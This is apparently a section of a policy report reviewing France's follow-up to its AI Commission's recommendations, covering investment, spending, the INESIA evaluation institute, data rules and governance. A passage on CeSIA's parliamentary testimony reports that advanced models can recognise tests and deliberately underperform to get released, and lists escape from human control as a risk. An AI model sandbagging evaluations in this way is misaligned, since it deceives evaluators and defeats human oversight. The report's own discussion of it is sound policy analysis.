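In May 2024, Macron promised an investment fund that seemed to respond to the Commission's proposal for a €10 billion "France & AI" fund. The state had still not adopted that proposal in November 2025, and no account has been found of money raised or invested by the fund Macron announced.

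Bpifrance has promised €10 billion, the amount the Commission recommended, but the plan relies on an existing public bank and so does not follow the Commission's design. The savings reform has not happened either.

The gap the fund was meant to fill remains. French AI start-ups raised €1.9 billion in 2024, but the Court of Auditors noted that European investors struggle to keep up when a company needs a very large sum. Mistral AI's main investors come from outside Europe, according to Valentin. No. 12 is *not carried out*, because the Commission's two central proposals under it have failed and Bpifrance's replacement has so far only been promised.

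### Competition and environmental cost

The Commission also wanted the state to anticipate market concentration in AI (No. 25). The problem is visible at Fouju, where one partner, Nvidia, designs nearly 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. The third phase's only measure aimed directly at concentration is its €25 million for chips and software. In November 2025 the Court of Auditors was still asking the state to watch takeovers of AI companies more closely. However, competition authorities work outside the AI budget, so this evidence is too limited to assign the recommendation a label.

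More has happened on environmental impact (No. 5). The French standards body Afnor has written a reference guide for "frugal" AI, meaning AI that uses less energy and data, which was being turned into an international standard in late 2025. Every scheme in the second phase had to measure its environmental impact, though the Court wanted better follow-up. About a dozen local authorities are testing frugal AI with €18.7 million from the state, under a 2023 scheme.

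Transparency about the new data centres is weaker. On 3 December 2026 the association Data for Good and its partners put a map of European data centres online. According to Loupia (2026), in *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest*, they estimated that a planned 400 MW centre at Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux, would use as much electricity as 730,000 households and as much water as 209,000 people. Such comparisons vary widely. AFP equated Fouju's 850 MW with 200,000 homes, but the ratio used for Gauriaguet would give about 1.5 million. Standard public figures for each site would make the sites comparable, and are roughly what the Commission had in mind. No. 5 is *partly carried out*.

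### Public spending against €5 billion a year

The second phase of the national AI strategy is the nearest audited match for the Commission's request.

| Second phase, 2023–2025 | € million | Share of one year's request (€5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed | 1,055 | 21% |
| Committed by 30 June 2025 | 830 | 17% |
| Paid by 30 June 2025 | 289 | 6% |

In two and a half years, the state paid out about three weeks' worth of the spending the Commission wanted. The report had led to no large increase in spending by mid-2025. However, the government did not arrive at this low total by cutting the Commission's proposed budget, since it had fixed most of these sums before the report.

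The gap looks smaller if we count the €3.4 billion that France 2030 as a whole had committed to AI by the end of 2024. Over the roughly three years since the plan began, that is about €1 billion a year, a fifth of the request. This wider figure is in some ways fairer, because the Commission's estimate also included chips and infrastructure. But the €3.4 billion is only an estimate, and the Court of Auditors noted that France 2030's contribution to AI includes cloud computing, mobile networks and even nuclear energy, which France would have wanted without AI.

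Independent checks are also missing. The Sénat found in 2026 that the committee supervising France 2030 had published no report in 2025, for the second year in a row, although the law requires one every year.

The government says that attracting private capital was always its aim. Macron told investors that France already had the talent, the land and a surplus of low-carbon electricity, and that its main weakness was slowness. On this view, the state should remove obstacles and let private investors pay. In June 2026, replying to Balanant's *Intelligence artificielle*, Lescure similarly called for investment in AI companies, data centres and electricity so that the whole production chain would be in France and Europe.

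The Court accepts much of this. It wants the private investment of 2025 to continue and agrees that the state can't finance data centres alone. But it argues that company adoption, training and public services received too little attention, and that the third phase offered even less money than the first two. The Commission's own figures support this criticism, since computing power (No. 14) made up only €1 billion of its €27 billion, or less than 4%. Even if investors build everything they promised, teachers will still need retraining and ministries will still need modernising.

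Lahaye's sources also doubt that the investment makes France more independent. American companies dominate the market, and a 2018 US law lets American authorities obtain data that those companies store abroad. The head of one French operator estimated that French firms account for less than 10% of the sector's economic weight.

In his written question (No. 16957, published on 14 July 2026), Valentin asked the government to report on the first two phases, target by target. One target was to capture 10% to 15% of the world market for AI in devices by 2025. He also asked which decisions had stalled while the post of national AI coordinator was vacant for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026. The National Assembly's page for the question showed no ministerial answer a week after publication, and no later answer has turned up.

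## What is INESIA, and how did evaluation, data rules and governance change?

INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, is the most visible new institution to follow the AI Commission's report. The state set aside €36 million for it, more than twice the €15 million over five years that the Commission had wanted for evaluation. But INESIA is a partnership of four existing bodies rather than a separate organisation, and by mid-2025 the state had committed none of the money.

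### Where the idea came from

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well and how safely it works. A tester might check how often a medical tool gives a wrong answer, or whether someone can trick a chatbot into helping with a cyberattack. In recommendation No. 24, the AI Commission asked for an evaluation system with both public and private testers. Before INESIA existed, the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, proposed something stronger, a French AI authority.

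France also faced pressure from abroad. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the same day Macron promised a programme to evaluate advanced AI, France joined nine other countries and the European Union in backing cooperation between such institutes. In November 2024 it became a founding member of the institutes' international network, and it set up its own institute two months later.

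Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two of the research institute's staff, describes INESIA as France's contribution to this network. The interviewees also say that INESIA's future members had already worked together for more than a year, under even older agreements. The Commission's report may have helped, but France would have needed such a body anyway.

### Four existing bodies under one name

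Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise (DGE) steer it. INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot employ people or sign contracts in its own name, and its members have to do both.

LNE (2025), one of INESIA's four members, lists three missions for the institute: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The last column of the table is an inference from each member's usual work.

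| Member | What it is | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | National cybersecurity agency | Protecting AI systems from attack, and judging how they could help attackers |
| Inria | Research institute for digital science | New methods of evaluation |
| LNE | National metrology and testing laboratory | Tests of performance and reliability |
| PEReN | The state's centre of expertise in digital regulation | Technical help for regulators |

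INESIA's members already had a lot of experience evaluating AI systems. LNE says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations in over 15 years, covering robots and systems that process language or images. Much of that work must predate today's general-purpose models, which are harder to test because they have no single task. Inria and PEReN had already worked together on RegalIA, a project for auditing the algorithms of online platforms.

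INESIA has no enforcement powers under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission supervises the most capable general-purpose models, and national authorities deal with most other systems. In September 2025 the French government proposed dividing the national work among existing regulators, with the consumer protection directorate as coordinator. Two INESIA members, PEReN and ANSSI, would provide technical support in their own capacity rather than through INESIA. This is close to what the AI Commission wanted, since it had argued against a single French authority.

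### How much money has INESIA received?

The Court of Auditors found that the state had programmed €36 million for INESIA but had committed none of it by 30 June 2025. This was a warning sign but not yet a failure, because the institute was only five months old and the AI clusters had waited about as long between Macron's announcement and the funding decision.

The next clear evidence of funding came in September 2026, when Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, describes the programme as part of France 2030 and as a scientific roadmap for AI evaluation and security. It does not say whether the €13.5 million is part of INESIA's €36 million. If it is, 38% of that budget now has a known use. Otherwise, the state is spending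 more on evaluation than the INESIA figure suggests, and there is still no public sign of how the €36 million has been used.

Both sums are generous by the AI Commission's standards but small internationally. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI safety institute £100 million in 2023, about three times INESIA's whole budget.

### What has INESIA done so far?

INESIA did some of its early work through the international network. In 2025 France joined several other countries in testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The tests, run in several languages, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Such exercises let a new institute learn methods and compare results with few resources.

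INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, 22 months after its launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article presented AI safety as a field where France hopes to have influence despite being far behind the United States and China in building models. The work is too recent for any outside assessment.

Demand for testing has grown faster than agreement on how to do it. According to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026), ANSSI was receiving many requests to assess products that contain AI. In August 2026 it sought an outside contractor to review its approach to future evaluations. The timing suggests that the agency had not settled its method a year and a half after INESIA began, though seeking a second opinion is also good practice.

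We found no public headcount for INESIA and no agreement giving it access to companies' unreleased models. An institute that can test only public models will find dangerous abilities after the public has access to them.

### Is a light federation enough?

France needed an institute quickly in early 2025, and creating a new public body would have taken much longer than federating existing ones. Most of the state's relevant specialists already worked for the four members, so a separate institute would have had to recruit them away or compete with company salaries to hire others. Some of the work also requires ANSSI's access to classified information.

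The drawback of this arrangement is that INESIA's work is nobody's first duty. When ANSSI has too many requests, its own duties compete with the institute's programme. A company that wants to share an unreleased model has to deal with one or more of the members, each with its own legal powers and secrecy rules. If the work goes badly, four bodies and two supervisors share responsibility.

INESIA's independence is a harder problem, because its members and supervisors could have to judge products they have funded or companies that are their customers. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, recorded in Opecst's *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA »* (2026), Alexis Bacot said that the state's policies aim to support French suppliers of AI, because users will otherwise leave for more competitive products. The DGE also oversees the Pionniers de l'IA funding scheme, which Inria helps to run.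 LNE offers services to companies that must comply with the AI Act.

None of this proves INESIA's results will be biased. Its four members have different interests, which offers some protection, and a new institute would also depend on government money. But INESIA would be more credible with a published budget, a director who answers for its findings, and a rule that it publishes results even when they embarrass a French company.

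A federation is probably good enough for testing ordinary products, where LNE has long experience. It looks much weaker for testing the most advanced models, which requires a permanent team, a lot of computing power and early access to them. France could keep the federation for ordinary products and have a small, funded unit test the most advanced models. No. 24 is *partly carried out*. The institute exists and a research programme has a budget, but little of the private half of the system is visible, and the state has not shown that it has spent INESIA's own money.

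### Did the AI Commission dismiss severe risks?

Some critics thought the AI Commission asked for too little on safety because it did not take the worst risks seriously. The *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report* called the Commission's work a missed opportunity. Its main charge was that the Commission had ignored the views of a significant share of AI experts without giving reasons.

The AI Commission's report addressed the subject in a chapter called "Should we prepare for an AI that's smarter than us?" The dispute is over how fairly the Commission treated the experts who were worried. The draft English summary of the counter-report left blanks for the numbers of experts and organisations that supported it, so it doesn't show how widely people shared the complaint.

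The critics have a better argument in the Commission's spending plan, which gave evaluation €15 million out of €27 billion, or about 0.06%. Testing costs far less than chips or data centres, but such a small share still suggests that severe risks had little influence on the Commission's priorities.

Two years later, some members of Parliament had similar concerns. At the April 2026 hearing, Senator Corinne Narassiguin said that people had rather neglected existential risks in favour of shorter-term ones from everyday use. One example of work on shorter-term risks is a report published by the Élysée, in which a commission of experts examined how generative AI affects users' mental health, emotional attachments and critical thinking, especially among children.

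Arthur Grimonpont of CeSIA, an independent French centre for AI safety, described four severe risks to the same hearing: large-scale manipulation of information, help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. On the last risk, he said that advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly if they judge that a high score would reduce their chances of release. Researchers have seen this at least in experiments. This is a serious problem for INESIA, because a reassuring test result may then be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use.

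CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of evidence is not neutral. But the government has moved closer to its position. One of INESIA's three missions is to secure advanced models, and by late 2026 Macron was treating AI as a matter of national security.

### The Paris summit and Current AI

The AI Commission's diplomatic recommendation (No. 22) mainly proposed an international fund for AI in the public interest and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. The Paris summit of February 2025 was France's best chance to win support for them. Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the Commission, organised the summit as Macron's special envoy.

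The summit, better known for the €109 billion in investment pledges, ended with a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, not the world organisation the Commission had asked for. The declaration had about 60 signatories, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. In March 2025 Chappaz told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, that the summit had been an immense success. The Court of Auditors also called it a success, and credited it with confirming France's international standing. That is a fair judgement of the attendance and the publicity.

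The recommended fund made more progress. At the summit, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a foundation that supports open data, open tools and other AI projects in the public interest. It started with $400 million in pledges and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years. Martin Tisné, who led the project, had been a member of the AI Commission, so the link to the recommendation is unusually direct. But Current AI is a partnership with private donors and has no authority over states.

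France has continued to prefer voluntary promises. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron invited researchers, practitioners and business figures to the Élysée on 9 November 2026 to discuss AI safety. The same day, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

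Grimonpont had asked Parliament for a binding treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is much closer to the Commission's idea. CeSIA had helped start an earlier appeal for international "red lines" on AI, which twelve Nobel laureates signed. No. 22 is *partly carried out*, because the fund exists in another form but the organisation does not exist.

### Personal and health data

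The AI Commission wanted the CNIL, the data protection authority, to make innovation easier (No. 15). The CNIL has moved some way towards this within existing law. In June 2025 it explained when a "legitimate interest" allows developers to train models on personal data without each person's consent, provided they protect people's rights. This was useful to companies, which had complained of uncertainty, but the CNIL had begun its guidance on AI in 2023, before the Commission's report.

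Most data protection law is European, so a larger change would have to come from the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule on AI training to that law. We found no confirmation that the CNIL's legal mandate now includes innovation. Recommendation 15 is *partly carried out*.

Health data (No. 10) was far more expensive, at €3 billion. The Commission wanted to abolish some prior authorisations and make it easier for researchers to use hospital records. France already had a national platform for this, the Health Data Hub, which it funded in the first phase of its national AI strategy. A European regulation in force since March 2025 will require every member state to organise access to health data for research, but most of those rules apply only from 2029.

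In November 2025 the Court of Auditors was still recommending better access to data for AI, along with stronger protection of sensitive data and storage under French or European control. It suggested considering federated learning, in which a model trains at each hospital on its own records, so the hospitals do not have to pool them. That could reduce the conflict between access and privacy, though hospitals would still have to record their data in compatible ways.

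AI Factory France, part of a European programme, may help with the practical side. Selma Souihel of Inria told the April 2026 hearing that the project, launched in 2025, gives users a single point of access to computing power, data and models. She said the quality and labelling of medical images were among the problems organisations could solve together. But there is no sign that new spending has come near €3 billion or that the government has abolished the authorisations. On this evidence, No. 10 is *not carried out*.

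### Cultural data, copyright and open systems

Developers train AI models on large numbers of books, articles, songs and images, often without paying the rights holders. The AI Commission proposed infrastructure to help developers and rights holders find each other and agree on terms (No. 16), and asked France to apply the European Union's transparency rules (No. 17).

The second request counts as *already under way* here because governments had agreed on the AI Act before the Commission reported. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor who had sat on the AI Commission, led French work on what the summary should contain. A summary can show which large collections a developer used, but it rarely lets an individual author prove that a model copied a particular book.

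In 2025 the government convened talks between developers and rights holders, but they did not reach a general agreement on payment. That December, senators proposed a bill under which a court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if there were signs of it, unless the developer showed otherwise. The Senate's culture committee was discussing copyright and AI training on 1 April 2026, according to the record of the next day's hearing. The Court of Auditors also wanted better protection of intellectual property.

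These efforts mainly concern who can sue whom. The Commission proposed a marketplace to make lawful data easier to buy, but none has appeared at national scale, so Recommendation 16 is classed as *not carried out*.

Support for open AI systems (No. 4) has gone further. The national strategy pays to maintain free software that researchers would otherwise struggle to keep up to date, through the P16 project and Probabl, a company that grew out of Inria. The best-known example is scikit-learn, a widely used set of machine-learning tools. Souihel warned that openness alone does not make France independent, because American or Chinese developers control many open projects. The recommendation also covered outside inspection of AI systems, and progress on that depends on the access INESIA obtains. No. 4 is *partly carried out*.

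### Who steers AI policy?

The AI Commission asked for strong national governance (No. 23). The need was clear from the first phase of the national AI strategy, in which the Court of Auditors counted more than twenty bodies directly involved, some without a clearly defined role. The second phase was simpler to finance but still complex to run. In April 2026 Inria coordinated research and higher education, while the DGE and the state's investment secretariat oversaw the main scheme for industrial projects.

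The government has added a committee of ministers for AI and the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, the successor to the old digital council. The new council has 17 members, including two deputies and two senators. Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of ANSSI, co-chair it.

The council can react quickly. Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) is a short note on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. The council published it in April 2026, while reactions to the model still ranged, in the council's words, from panic to denial. But the council only advises, so it cannot settle a dispute between ministries or move money between schemes.

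In November 2025 the Court of Auditors recommended that the government create a body that could do more, a secretariat-general for AI, by the end of the year. It would coordinate ministries and evaluate results. No evidence has turned up that the government created it by then or since. That deadline and the Court's February 2026 deadline for a broader strategy both fell while the post of national AI coordinator was vacant. No. 23 is *partly carried out*, because there are more forums for discussing AI policy but no stronger central body to direct it.

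Security concerns have involved the President more closely in AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, reported that Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI on 14 October 2026. This is a restricted meeting of ministers and security chiefs, and it can give orders that an advisory council cannot. But its attention does not guarantee progress elsewhere. Companies' new cybersecurity duties still required a law that the Assemblée nationale had not debated in full session, almost two years after the European deadline.
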